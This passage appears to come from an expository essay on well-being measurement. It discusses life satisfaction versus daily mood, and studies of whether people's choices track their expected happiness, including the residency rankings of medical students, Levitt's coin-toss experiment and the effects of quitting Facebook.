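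Only about 15% of the unemployed people whom the interviewers approached took part, and a comparison of different people can't show how losing a job affects any one of them. In *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022) instead followed the same German workers, all at high risk of losing their jobs, surveying them every month and measuring their mood with experience sampling. Among those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs or plant closures, life satisfaction fell between the last month in work and the first month out of it, but mood did not.

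This is better evidence that the disagreement is real, though it may miss some of the harm. The workers already had reason to expect unemployment, so their mood could have fallen before their last month in work. The evidence also covers only the early months of unemployment, before many people use up their savings.

Other studies are more mixed. In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) found no clear saddening effect in a representative British survey, but work was again one of the least enjoyable activities. In an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists, they report that unemployed people enjoyed their days more on average than employed people. But Lawes and colleagues also cite American diary research in which unemployed people were sadder and more often in pain, and a meta-analysis in which unemployment lowered mood about as much as life satisfaction. Results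 in that meta-analysis ranged from a steep fall in mood to a marked rise, probably because the studies measured mood differently and in different groups.

In *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being*, Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025) again measured both life satisfaction and mood, with more than 23,000 monthly observations. They found that unemployment was especially harmful to life satisfaction when people had little hope of finding another job. This suggests that people consider their future when they rate their lives, as they should.

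### Parenthood

Children seem to bring more good and bad daily emotions without changing how people rate their lives overall. Princeton University's *Americans with and without children at home report similar life satisfaction* (2014) describes research by Deaton and Arthur Stone on 1.8 million Americans. They focused on people aged 34 to 46 because about 90% of those living with children at that age are the children's parents. People with children at home rated their lives higher, but most of the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for income, education, health and religion. People with children also reported more happiness, smiling and enjoyment the day before, as well as more worry, stress and anger.

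A single mood score would hide this pattern, because the extra joy and the extra stress would partly cancel out. A life satisfaction score hides it too. A government that wanted to know whether parents needed help would learn more from the separate questions about stress and worry than from either score.

Deaton argues that nobody should expect parents to have better lives just because they wanted children. Some people like oranges and others like apples, and there is no reason for orange eaters to be better off. This reasonably explains why the averages are similar, but it also means that they can't show how having a child would change a particular person's life. Deaton adds that the argument doesn't apply where people are under strong pressure to have children. According to Live Science, he and Stone also used data on 1.07 million people in 161 countries. Deaton says that in many poor countries,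 parents rate their lives lower on average.

*Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?* (Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues, 2026) measured life satisfaction, emotions and meaning in life among 5,556 people in ten countries. After adjusting for whether people had a partner, it found little difference between parents and others, except that parents reported slightly more meaning. The only specific negative emotions in the questionnaire were guilt and sadness, so this doesn't contradict the American finding about stress. The study also used convenience samples, so the result is less reliable than the number of countries suggests.

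### Which measure to follow

The case for following life satisfaction is strongest for unemployment. A person who has been out of work for a year may be losing skills, savings and a sense of purpose, and can take these losses into account when rating their life. A diary of their mood on a single day can't capture them. After adjusting for income and other differences, Knabe and colleagues found that the unemployed had more pleasant weekdays than the employed. A government that cared only about mood might therefore do best to pay people their wages to stay at home, which would be an odd policy.

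Those who prefer mood measures can accept part of that conclusion, since it may be a good argument for shorter hours or better jobs. They can also question the life satisfaction ratings. Asking unemployed people about their life as a whole reminds them that they have no job, which they may hardly think about for most of the day. If so, the ratings exaggerate how much unemployment affects them. Their answers may also reflect what other people think of the unemployed.

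These are reasons to check the ratings, but not to dismiss them. People who remember that they are unemployed when they rate their lives are not making a mistake, and someone can enjoy an afternoon with friends while correctly believing that their life is going badly.

Daily mood is the better measure for someone in pain. A person with frequent headaches may rate their life highly because they have a good career and a happy family, but they suffer during each headache. Kahneman and Deaton take no position on which measure should guide policy, but they suggest that fewer people would object to a policy of reducing suffering than to one of making happy people happier, and that measures of emotional pain could be useful for reducing suffering.

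Reporting both measures helps because they can point to different remedies. In the German study, the low life satisfaction of the unemployed is a reason to help them find work, while the low net affect of the employed during working hours is a reason to improve their jobs. A scheme that pushed people into unpleasant jobs might raise their life satisfaction but worsen their daily mood, and officials would need both measures to notice. But if the measures support different programmes and a ministry can afford only one, it still has to decide how much weight to give each measure.

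### What better measurement could settle

Some of the disagreement comes from poor measurement of mood, because one day is a noisy guide to how someone usually feels. In the Gallup survey, no measure of feeling correlated with the ladder at more than 0.31, and in the German study net affect on a single day correlated with life satisfaction at 0.32. Killingsworth averaged dozens of reports per person and found a correlation of 0.61. That figure may be somewhat too high, because he asked about life satisfaction on the same app with a similar scale, perhaps sometimes while people were in an unusually good or bad mood. Still, better sampling of mood should bring the two measures closer together.

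The wording of the life question also matters. Kahneman and Deaton used the ladder, which makes people think about wealth and status, so it may exaggerate the importance of income. Researchers could test for this by randomly giving people either the ladder or a life satisfaction question in a survey that also measures mood. They could also follow laid-off workers for several years to see whether their mood falls later, and ask parents how strongly they felt joy and stress, not only whether they felt them.

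Even perfect data would not settle every disagreement about how well someone's life is going. Suppose a man has been unemployed for ten years, and a complete record shows that his days have been as pleasant as those of his employed neighbor. He knows this, and still thinks his life has gone badly because he wanted to be an engineer. A hedonist would say he is as well off as his neighbor. Someone who thinks it matters whether people achieve their aims would say he is worse off. Similarly, even if researchers established exactly how much more joy and stress parents feel than other people, readers could still disagree about whether an intense life is better than a calm one.

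## Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

The unemployed man who wanted to be an engineer cares about something besides how pleasant his days are. If most people are like him, they will often choose things that make them less happy, and a government that maximised happiness would give them something they weren't aiming for. Economists who use happiness surveys in place of choices usually assume that people do aim at happiness but misjudge how to get it. If they are right, happiness data may show what people would have chosen had they known better.

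To test whether people choose what they expect to make them happiest, researchers have to compare choices with anticipated well-being, not with well-being measured later. Suppose Ed and Fay each buy a house in the suburbs, and both end up less happy than they would have been in a flat in town. Ed underestimated the commute, so he expected to be happier in the house. Fay expected to be happier in the flat but wanted a garden for her children. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two cases by surveying Ed and Fay's happiness a year later, but they could by asking for forecasts on the day they bought, because Ed's choice matched his forecast and Fay's didn't.

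### Thirteen imaginary decisions

The job survey about sleep and pay comes from a larger 2012 study by Benjamin and colleagues, which used 13 imaginary decisions. The 2,699 respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. When the same people said which option they would choose and which would be better for their happiness or life satisfaction, the two answers agreed 83% of the time on average.

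Agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95%, depending on the decision and the questionnaire. The table shows how often the answers conflicted, and in which direction. The figures for students exclude those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Decision | Group | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | National sample | 7% | 1% |
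| More sleep or more pay | Waiting room | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more pay | Students | 23% | 1% |
| Being near friends or more pay | Waiting room | 14% | 2% |
| Short commute or low rent | Waiting room | 11% | 5% |
| Visiting family or saving the fare | Students | 12% | 5% |
| Interesting internship or one that helps a career | Students | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange | Students | 3% | 2% |

The researchers included the fruit question as a check on their method, since little besides enjoyment is at stake, and in 95% of answers the choice matched the option expected to bring more happiness. They based the internship question and three others on what students had named as their most important life decisions. Expected happiness explained choices less well in these four questions than in most of the others. So the assumption that people choose what they expect to make them happiest is more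 accurate for snacks than for the decisions that mostly interest governments, such as those about jobs and housing.

In all seven decisions that traded money against something else, more people chose the money than expected to be happier with it. Well-being valuation therefore probably puts a higher price on things like parks than people would choose to pay. Errors in people's forecasts could offset this, but there is no particular reason to expect them to.

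Benjamin and colleagues examined what else mattered using the students' ratings of the options on twelve aspects of well-being, including expected happiness. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, the other eleven aspects together for 21%, and all twelve for 41%. In the model with all twelve, a one-point rise in expected happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale. The next largest effects were 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

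Adding the other aspects raised the figure only from 38% to 41% on average, but the increase varied widely across decisions. In the internship decision, the figure rose from 24% to 37%. The model also overstates the influence of happiness. If an option offers something the survey didn't ask about, and that thing both makes people happier and matters to them for its own sake, the model attributes part of its influence to happiness.

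### Could the survey have created the conflicts?

People asked both what they would choose and what would make them happier may try to make their answers match, and 20% of the students said they had. Others may assume that a researcher who asks two questions wants two different answers. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked some people only one of the questions. Across 13 comparable decisions, the share favoring an option differed between the two questions by 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, and by 7.4 points when different people answered each. Asking the same people both questions seems to have exaggerated the gap by up to half, but most of the gap remained when different people answered.

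Careless answers would also produce conflicts between people's choices and their happiness answers. For example, if people found happiness harder to judge than choice, their happiness answers would be closer to an even split in every decision. In the waiting room, happiness answers were closer to an even split in two decisions, and choices were closer in three. The researchers also had 230 students take the survey twice, so they could estimate how noisy the answers were and correct for it. After the correction, purpose, control, family happiness and status still predicted choices, and people's own happiness predicted them more strongly than before.

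Temptation is another possible explanation. For example, someone might expect to take the money but wish they wouldn't. In 28% of cases, people expected to choose a different option from the one they wanted themselves to choose. The other aspects still mattered when the researchers excluded these cases, or when they used the choice people wanted to make instead of the one they expected to make.

The 83% also overstates how many people care only about happiness, because someone whose answers agree at one salary may give conflicting answers at another. Some patients in the waiting room compared a career that would leave a legacy with an easier life, which was offered at three incomes. Among those who ranked the easier life higher as its income rose, an average of 12% gave conflicting answers at each income, but 22% did so at one or more.

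None of these checks addresses the fact that the choices were hypothetical. A student who says they would take the dull internship might choose differently if they actually had to spend a summer doing it.

### How medical students ranked hospitals

*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin and colleagues, 2014) examines how American medical students rank residencies, a real choice with high stakes. A residency is the three to seven years of hospital training that most graduates do after medical school. Students rank the programmes where they interviewed, the programmes rank the students, and a national system matches them.

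The system gives students a reason to rank programmes honestly. In its basic form, each student first applies to their top choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, where they can displace applicants the programme ranks lower. This continues until nobody has another application to make. Because all places stay provisional until the end, a student rejected by her first choice has the same chance at her second as if she had ranked it first. Putting a safer programme first can't improve her result and could lose her a place she would have preferred.

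The actual system has extra rules, such as those for couples who want to live in the same city, but simulations suggest that nearly all students still do best by listing their true preferences. In the survey, 17% said their list didn't reflect their true preferences, mostly because of family or location. Excluding these students doesn't change the conclusions.

The 561 respondents came from 23 medical schools. They answered after the deadline for submitting their lists but before they knew their match. This was typically 11 days after they had submitted, so their beliefs had little time to change. They reported their top four programmes in order, then rated each from 1 to 100 on how happy they would feel on a typical day, how satisfied they would be with life, and where it would put them on the ladder. They also rated nine features: prestige, social life, location, anxiety, stress, whether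 life would seem worthwhile, career prospects, control over life and, for those with partners, how desirable the programme was for the partner.

The researchers estimated how strongly each feature predicted the students' actual rankings and, separately, the rankings implied by their well-being ratings. The table gives some of these coefficients, and its last two rows give trade-off rates calculated from them.

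| Feature | Actual ranking | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Desirability for partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| *Points of social life worth one point of prestige* | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *Points of social life worth one point of desirability for partner* | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

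If two programmes differ by d points on a feature with coefficient b and are otherwise the same, the probability that a student ranks the better one higher is

1 / (1 + exp(−b × d / 100))

For a 20-point difference in prestige, this gives 62% in the actual rankings, 53% for life satisfaction and 50%, the same as chance, for happiness.

The students' choices imply that they would give up about 1.6 points of social life for a point of prestige. Their expected life satisfaction implies a rate of about 0.3, so an analyst who used it to infer their trade-offs would be wrong by a factor of six. Across all nine features, with the coefficients scaled to be comparable, the median error was 63% for the ladder, 73% for life satisfaction and 99% for happiness.

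One explanation is that the students were accepting a few hard years in return for more happiness later. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues asked how happy students expected to be in the first ten years of their career, the rest of it, and retirement. They combined these forecasts with the one for the residency, using the weights that best predicted the students' rankings. The median error was still 87%. This counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the forecasts were vague. In 53% of comparisons between programmes, students expected to be equally happy in the first ten years of their career.

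Only about 18% of the students contacted completed the survey, so the coefficients may not apply to medical students in general. But if well-being data generally gave the same trade-off rates as choices, they should have done so in this group too. The students had also just written down their rankings and may have adjusted their well-being ratings to fit, so the real gap is probably larger than the measured one.

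### Agreeing on most pairs, disagreeing on trade-offs

The same students' well-being ratings predicted their choices quite well. When a student gave one of two programmes a higher ladder rating, they had also ranked that programme higher 80% of the time. The figure was 77% for life satisfaction and 71% for happiness.

A hypothetical example shows how this is possible. Suppose a student rates the City programme at 80 for prestige and 60 for social life. The student rates the Coast programme at 60 for prestige, higher than City for social life, and the same on everything else. Using the coefficients for actual rankings, Coast's social life would have to be about 31 points better (20 × 2.5 / 1.6) to make up for its lower prestige. Using the coefficients for the ladder, about 6 points (20 × 0.9 / 3.2) would be enough.

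The two methods conflict only when Coast's social life is between 6 and 31 points better than City's. Below that range both favor City, and above it both favor Coast. A student who rarely faces a choice in that range could show almost perfect agreement between the methods, even though their trade-off rates differ more than fivefold.

Many real pairs were easy in this way. In 16% of all real pairs, one programme was at least as good as the other on all nine features, so students faced no trade-off. Agreement was also higher when students liked one programme much more than the other. Among pairs with different ladder ratings, the ratings matched the actual order for 78% of first and second choices and 90% of first and fourth choices.

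Predicting a choice is therefore much easier than recovering a trade-off rate. If a ministry wants to know which of two very unequal options people would prefer, happiness data may be good enough. But hard decisions usually involve giving up one good thing for another, such as income for quiet, and the two methods are most likely to conflict on these decisions. Well-being valuation requires the trade-off rate, so the 83% agreement in the 2012 study is no reason to trust the prices it produces. An index that weights many aspects of well-being by people's preferences is one attempt to include what the usual measures leave out.

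### Changes people could make now

Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2015), in *Do People Seek to Maximize Their Subjective Well‐Being?*, asked 2,632 Americans about their own lives instead of imaginary ones. Each respondent rated their life satisfaction, their place on the ladder or their recent feelings, then said whether they could think of changes they could make now that would improve that rating. The researchers reasoned that people who already do all they can for their well-being should find this hard, and that anyone who could easily improve their rating but chooses not to must care about something else.

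With some prompting, between 65% and 78% of respondents thought of a change that would raise their well-being score, depending on the measure. Many of the changes were about health, such as exercising more. Only 34% to 39% said that any of their changes would be easy. Some held back because other goals mattered more to them: 10.6% for life satisfaction, 11.7% for the ladder and 13.3% for feelings. Fleurbaey and Schwandt conclude that close to 90% of people seek to maximise their subjective well-being.

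They acknowledge that this is an upper bound, and it may be far too high. A woman who took a demanding job years ago to support her parents may have no easy way to be happier now, so she would count as a maximiser. Among people who did have an easy change available, about a third said other goals were more important. Most of the rest said they had wanted to make the change but until recently couldn't, and some of them blamed a lack of self-discipline.

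About a third of the competing goals concerned family, and about a fifth each concerned work and money. Around 16% of people under 40 put other goals first, compared with 6% to 8% of those aged 60 or over. In a later summary, Fleurbaey and Schwandt (2016) add that people who try to maximise their well-being report less of it than those who don't, partly because they have fewer opportunities. An unemployed person, for example, may have little to give up for others.

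Fleurbaey and Schwandt also question the idea that people trade their life satisfaction for other goods. They think nobody wants a higher score for its own sake. In their view, people work out the score when an interviewer asks, based on the things they care about, but perhaps weighting them differently than when they choose. If so, the medical students' ratings summarized their goals but gave prestige too little weight, and the students weren't giving up life satisfaction for prestige.

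This is plausible for life satisfaction but less so for mood, because people do want to be in a good mood for its own sake. It also fits the evidence that life satisfaction tracks choices more closely. In the Denver waiting room, life satisfaction conflicted with choice 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of the two happiness questions.

### Choosing between whole lives

Researchers can also ask people directly how much happiness they would give up for other things. Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2015), in *Would You Choose to be Happy?*, asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to trade off happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. In the version published in 2017, they report that people on average preferred happiness to all of these except health. People also cared more about feeling good than about being satisfied with life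 or finding it worthwhile.

This result is consistent with the finding that life satisfaction predicts choices better than happiness does, because feeling good can be the most valuable single thing in a life and still be a poor summary of the rest. It is harder to explain why happiness ranked above family here, when family ranked far higher in the 2022 survey of aspects. The rankings probably depend on how much of each good was at stake in the questions.

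Whether people choose happiness also depends on who is asked. LSE's *Would you choose to be happy* reports that richer people generally preferred money to happiness. It suggests that people who got rich without becoming as happy as they hoped may find it easier to pretend that happiness doesn't matter than to question their goal. But people who care more about money may be more likely to get rich in the first place. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people to choose between happiness and health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones. They may know better what happiness or health is worth, or they may just prefer what they already have.

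### A replication in South Africa

The studies described above all come from rich countries. In *Choice and Happiness in South Africa*, Szabó and Ujhelyi (2017) adapted the 2012 survey for townships near Pretoria, where they interviewed people from 966 households with an average income of about $600 a month. Across eight decisions, respondents' choices matched what they expected to make them happier 87% of the time, compared with 77% in the Cornell survey, which used the most similar questions. In South Africa, 38% of respondents gave conflicting answers in at least one decision, compared with 82% at Cornell.

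The South Africans also saw little conflict between happiness and their other goals. Their answers about the other eleven aspects accounted for 86% of the variation in which option they expected to make them happier, compared with 27% at Cornell. For a household short of money, having more may improve happiness, health and family life together. But the questions came at the end of a survey about water use, so some people may have been tired and given the same answer for every aspect.

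The choice between an apple and an orange suggests that at least some respondents were paying attention. Their choices conflicted with their happiness predictions 15% of the time, three times as often as at Cornell. Szabó and Ujhelyi (2017) explain in their *Appendix to “Choice and Happiness in South Africa”* that a rumor had long circulated in South Africa about someone handing out oranges infected with HIV. Of those who expected the orange to make them happier, 24% chose the apple, while only 7% of those who expected the apple to make them happier chose the orange. Expected effects on health also predicted this choice. These respondents cared about something besides enjoying the fruit, but a false belief led them to the apple. Their choice is therefore poor evidence of which fruit was better for them, even though it is good evidence of what they value.

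The tendency to favor money more when choosing than when predicting happiness was less consistent than in the American surveys. It reappeared when people chose between higher pay and earning more than their colleagues. 7% expected to be happier out-earning their colleagues but would choose the higher pay, and 4% expected to be happier with the higher pay but would choose to out-earn their colleagues. In another question about jobs, 9% expected to be happier with higher pay but would choose to live near friends, and 4% did the reverse. In both decisions, most people expected the higher pay to make them happier and would choose it.

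### Lay rationalism

Even if the conflicts are real, they may not show what people value. Benjamin and colleagues discuss the psychologist Christopher Hsee's theory of *lay rationalism*, on which people trying to be sensible give too little weight to how an option will feel and too much to payoffs and anything measured in numbers. A shopper might prefer the sound of one pair of speakers but buy another because it has more watts. On this view, people mistakenly let money or prestige influence their choices, and their forecast of happiness is the better guide.

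In one decision, students compared a higher-paid job where their colleagues would earn even more with a lower-paid job where their colleagues would earn less than they did. Of those who expected a difference in happiness, 14% expected to be happier in the lower-paid job but would choose the higher-paid one, and only 2% did the reverse. Hsee's theory predicts this pattern, but some of these students may have had good uses for the extra money that wouldn't make them happier, such as supporting their parents.

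The theory doesn't explain why medical students gave so much weight to their partners' wishes. A student who ranks a programme higher because her husband could find work nearby isn't being swayed by a number. Nor does the theory explain the weight people gave to family happiness and sense of purpose in the 2012 study. Prestige is less clear, since students could have cared about it or been misled by published scores. But if the scores were misleading them, hospital rankings should have helped to predict their choices, and Benjamin and colleagues found that such rankings and other objective measures explained almost none of the variation.

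At the end of the 2012 survey, the students gave their own view of any conflicts in their answers. Only 7% said these were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Many wrote that they would give up some happiness for family and friends, or for long-term goals such as a career. These responses are weak evidence against lay rationalism, since people who make that mistake think they are being sensible.

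A pilot question from the same project asked students to compare a world where women have the political and economic freedoms they gained in recent decades with one where they don't. Among students who didn't choose the world they expected to be happier in, more chose the one with these freedoms. This is harder for the theory to explain, because the question included no salary or score that could have misled students, and wanting women to be free is not a miscalculation.

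People probably give up some of their own happiness knowingly for their families and ideals, but their preference for higher pay may be partly a mistake. Researchers could test for this mistake by describing the same jobs once with their salaries and once with what those salaries would buy. If people stopped choosing the better-paid job when the salaries weren't shown, lay rationalism would be the more likely explanation.

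## When a choice lowers later well-being, was it a mistake?

Of three home buyers with low happiness scores, only Ed made a mistake, because he mispredicted how happy he would be in his house in the suburbs. Fay knowingly gave up some happiness for a garden. Gus enjoys his house mostly at weekends, and his score is low only because the survey asked about his mood on a Tuesday and so missed the benefit.

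Researchers could use forecasts made before the move to tell Ed from Fay, but not from Gus, because Ed and Gus both expected to be happier in the house. To tell all three apart, researchers would also need to ask whether each would buy the house again.

| Buyer | Expected well-being in the house, compared with the flat | Reported well-being afterwards | Would buy again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed, who mispredicted | Higher | Lower | No |
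| Fay, who wanted something else more | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Gus, whose benefit the survey missed | Higher | Lower | Yes |

None of these rows fits someone who expected to be less happy in the house, was less happy, and wouldn't buy it again. That person may have given in to temptation or to pressure from relatives, which is a different kind of mistake from Ed's.

These patterns are only clues. A buyer who looks like Gus may really be like Ed but unwilling to admit it. Ed himself may have forecast sensibly and been unlucky, for instance if his train line closed. Bad luck mostly averages out over many buyers, so a whole group doing worse than it expected is stronger evidence of mistaken forecasts. Researchers also have to estimate how happy the buyers would have been in the flat, which they can do best when the options are assigned at random.

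### Letting a coin decide

In *Heads or Tails*, Steven Levitt (2020) studied major life decisions by setting up a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. He surveyed them two and six months later. Of the 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 were about whether to quit a job and 1,686 about whether to end a relationship.

Participants did not have to follow the coin toss. For important decisions like these, people whose toss came up "change" were about 11 percentage points more likely to make a change than people whose toss came up "no change". Levitt's estimates imply that after six months the first group was also about 0.24 points happier, on a scale from 1 to 10. If the toss affected happiness only by changing what people did, the whole difference comes from the 11% or so whose decision it changed. The average effect on them is therefore 0.24 / 0.112, or about 2.15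 points.

That is a very large effect, but the margin of error runs from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. The estimate at two months was only 0.55 and could easily be due to chance. For quitting a job, the six-month estimate was 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale. Less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, had no clear effect on happiness. The experiment is better evidence that the important changes helped than of how much they helped.

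Many people also dropped out. The six-month estimate for important decisions uses 2,874 responses from 8,026 tosses, though some participants never received the second survey because the study had ended. To find out who was missing, Levitt used reports from friends or relatives whom some participants had named in advance. Of the participants who had followed the coin according to these reports, 75% completed the six-month survey, compared with 68% of the others. Levitt calculates that this difference could account for 25% to 30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months.

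The more serious danger is that people who made a change because of the coin toss answered mainly when they were happy. Levitt found no sign of this. Among participants whose friends thought them happier than average, 77% of those told to change responded, compared with 75% of those told not to. Among the less happy, the figures were 66% and 63%. But the check used only 478 friends' reports, and it could have missed a moderate bias that would matter because the study's result depends on a difference of a quarter of a point between the two groups.

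Participants might also have exaggerated their happiness to justify a drastic step. In a simple comparison of people who did and didn't make a change, the gap in happiness at six months was about the same in friends' ratings (1.4 points) as in participants' own (1.3 points). This is reassuring, though friends may believe what participants tell them. There were too few friends' ratings to repeat the estimate based on the coin.

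Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes, but there is another possible explanation for the gain in happiness. A man who can't decide whether to leave his wife may already expect to be happier alone, but feel that he owes it to her to stay. If the two considerations balance and he leaves because of a coin toss, he will be happier, but staying would not have been a mistake.

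If the considerations really had balanced, participants should have been about equally content with either decision. But two months after the toss, those who had made an important change because of the coin were much more likely to think they had decided correctly, and more likely to say they would decide the same way again. This favors Levitt's explanation, although people may defend a divorce more stubbornly than a decision to wait. Levitt asked participants how likely they were to make the change, but the results include no forecasts of how happy it would make them, so nobody can check directly whether they predicted this wrongly.

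The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's work. More importantly, they were undecided. So the results give someone who keeps wondering whether to quit a reason to take the idea more seriously, but they don't give someone who likes their job a reason to leave.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Social media seems to present the opposite problem, because people demand money to give up something that makes them feel slightly worse. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow, studied people who were paid to deactivate their Facebook accounts. Their subjective well-being improved, but they knew less about the news. They spent more time both with family and friends and watching television alone.

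The researchers asked participants how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook, before and after the experiment. This comes close to asking whether they would choose the same again. If people overvalue Facebook because they can't imagine being without it, they should ask for less after going without it. In an early summary, Allcott and Braghieri judged that such mistakes were probably minor compared with the large value people placed on Facebook. The published article gives these mistakes more weight, because participants did value Facebook less after time away. It suggests that the usual estimates of Facebook's value may be too high. Participants also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended, so some of their earlier use was probably a mistake or a habit, but most still wanted to be paid to leave.

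Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

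People who left Facebook for the longer period scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of these feelings, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve well-being by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

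Participants had agreed to leave the platform for $25 a week, so it was worth no more than that to them. But it was worth something, because the one-week group used it on about 90% of days once they could return without losing money. So they were choosing a service they valued, though at no more than $25 a week, even though it slightly worsened their mood. The experiment can't show what happens to people who would demand more than $25 a week to leave, because it excluded them.

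Users may partly mispredict how they will feel. The average effect is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes", which is too small for most users to notice in their own lives, so they wouldn't learn much from experience. But a modest benefit could also outweigh an effect this small, and the three questions about feelings don't measure benefits such as seeing a cousin's wedding photos or learning more about the election. The results include no forecasts and no second valuation, so they can't separate these explanations.

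The effect of quitting Facebook also depends on what people do instead. About three-quarters of the time people saved by leaving it went to other phone apps, as did all the time saved by leaving Instagram. A user who expects to spend that time on TikTok may be right that quitting would do little for them. The apps may also harm some users more than average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111, although Allcott and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

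### When everyone else is using it

In both experiments, participants left the platform while most of their friends stayed. Each person's use may be reasonable only because other people use it.

In a made-up example, a student called Maya and her classmates use Instagram. If it didn't exist, her social life would be fine. Compared with that, using it leaves her $10 a month worse off because it takes up her evenings, and quitting alone would leave her $50 a month worse off because she would miss invitations. She would therefore demand $40 a month to quit, and an economist using the standard method would count Instagram as a $40 monthly benefit to her. Yet she would pay up to $10 a month for it to disappear for everyone.

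The standard method goes wrong because it compares using Instagram with being the only one left out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this in experiments that gave college students a financial incentive to answer carefully. TikTok and Instagram both benefited the students by the standard method, but made them worse off once the researchers included the harm to people who don't use the platforms. They also report that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

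Maya hasn't made a mistake. She may predict her well-being perfectly, and she will say yes if asked whether she would sign up again. Her choice shows what she prefers given that others use Instagram, but she would rather not be in that situation. Researchers have to ask about the situation, as well as about her own account, to learn this.

This is a strong objection to treating use as proof of benefit, but it doesn't show that happiness data are better evidence than choices. Bursztyn and colleagues also relied on people's preferences, but gave them more options. If an experiment paid Maya to quit alone, she might become less happy, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that Instagram was good for her. Paying a whole year group to quit together would be a better test. The results for students also may not apply to older users, who may rely on a platform as their main way to keep up with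 distant relatives.

### Unhappy cities

People also seem to accept lower well-being when they choose where to live. Glaeser, Gottlieb and Ziv (2016), in *Unhappy Cities*, found that residents of declining American metropolitan areas reported being less happy than other people. If everyone cared only about happiness, people would leave unhappy cities for happier ones until rising rents and congestion made the happier ones no better.

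People still move to these cities, and newcomers appear to be as unhappy as long-term residents, which counts against the idea that the residents are simply stuck there. The limited historical data also suggest that the cities were already unhappy when they were prosperous, which counts against decline as the cause. Glaeser and colleagues conclude that people care about happiness but will trade it for other things. Money seems to be one of them, because residents of unhappier cities earn higher real wages (wages adjusted for local prices).

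Suppose a job in an unhappy city pays $5,000 a year more than the same job elsewhere, after adjusting for prices, and people who move there to take it rate their lives 0.1 points lower (both numbers are invented). That drop already includes any satisfaction from the extra money. If they foresaw the drop, they wanted the money for something that doesn't show up in their ratings, such as supporting their parents.

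The higher wages are some evidence that newcomers expected to be less happy there, since employers wouldn't need to pay extra for a drawback that nobody noticed. But the extra pay might make up for something else, such as cold winters, or reflect differences between the workers. Newcomers could also be unhappy because unhappy people are more likely to move there, or because each new group makes the same mistake. The study is good evidence that people don't always end up where they would be happiest, but weaker evidence that they intended this. Researchers could test whether they did by asking people before they move how satisfied they expect to be, then asking a year later how satisfied they are and whether they would move again.

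UBC News (2014) quotes Gottlieb as saying that policy-makers should not treat higher reported happiness "as an overriding objective". That is reasonable if the movers knew what they were giving up, but if they didn't, perhaps policy-makers should worry about a fall in happiness.

### Whether to doubt the choice or the measure

If people expected a choice to make them happier, it didn't, and they would now choose differently, there is good reason to discount that choice as evidence of what benefits them. The case for discounting it is stronger if people rarely make the choice or can't easily notice its effects, because they have little chance to learn. Levitt's results come closest to meeting this standard. Even these results show only that the choice is weak evidence of what benefits people, and whether a government should interfere is a separate question.

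There is more reason to doubt the measure when people who have tried both options keep making the same choice, and that choice has a benefit the survey didn't cover. The best response is to ask about that benefit, or to survey people at a different time. In Gus's case, a question about his weekends might be enough. If the gap remains after several good measures, people's sticking with the choice is weaker evidence that it benefits them, because habit and reluctance to admit a mistake can also explain it.

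In Fay's case, there is no reason to discount either the choice or the measure. The survey correctly shows that she is less happy, and her choice is good evidence that she wanted the garden for her children. To judge whether the house was good for Fay herself, an analyst still has to decide whether her children's enjoyment is part of her own good, and more data about her happiness will not settle that question.

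## Can happiness answers be compared and averaged?

A researcher has to compare ratings to say that Fay is less happy in her house than she would have been in the flat. A researcher studying thousands of buyers also has to average different people's ratings. Both steps assume that a given answer means roughly the same thing each time someone gives it.

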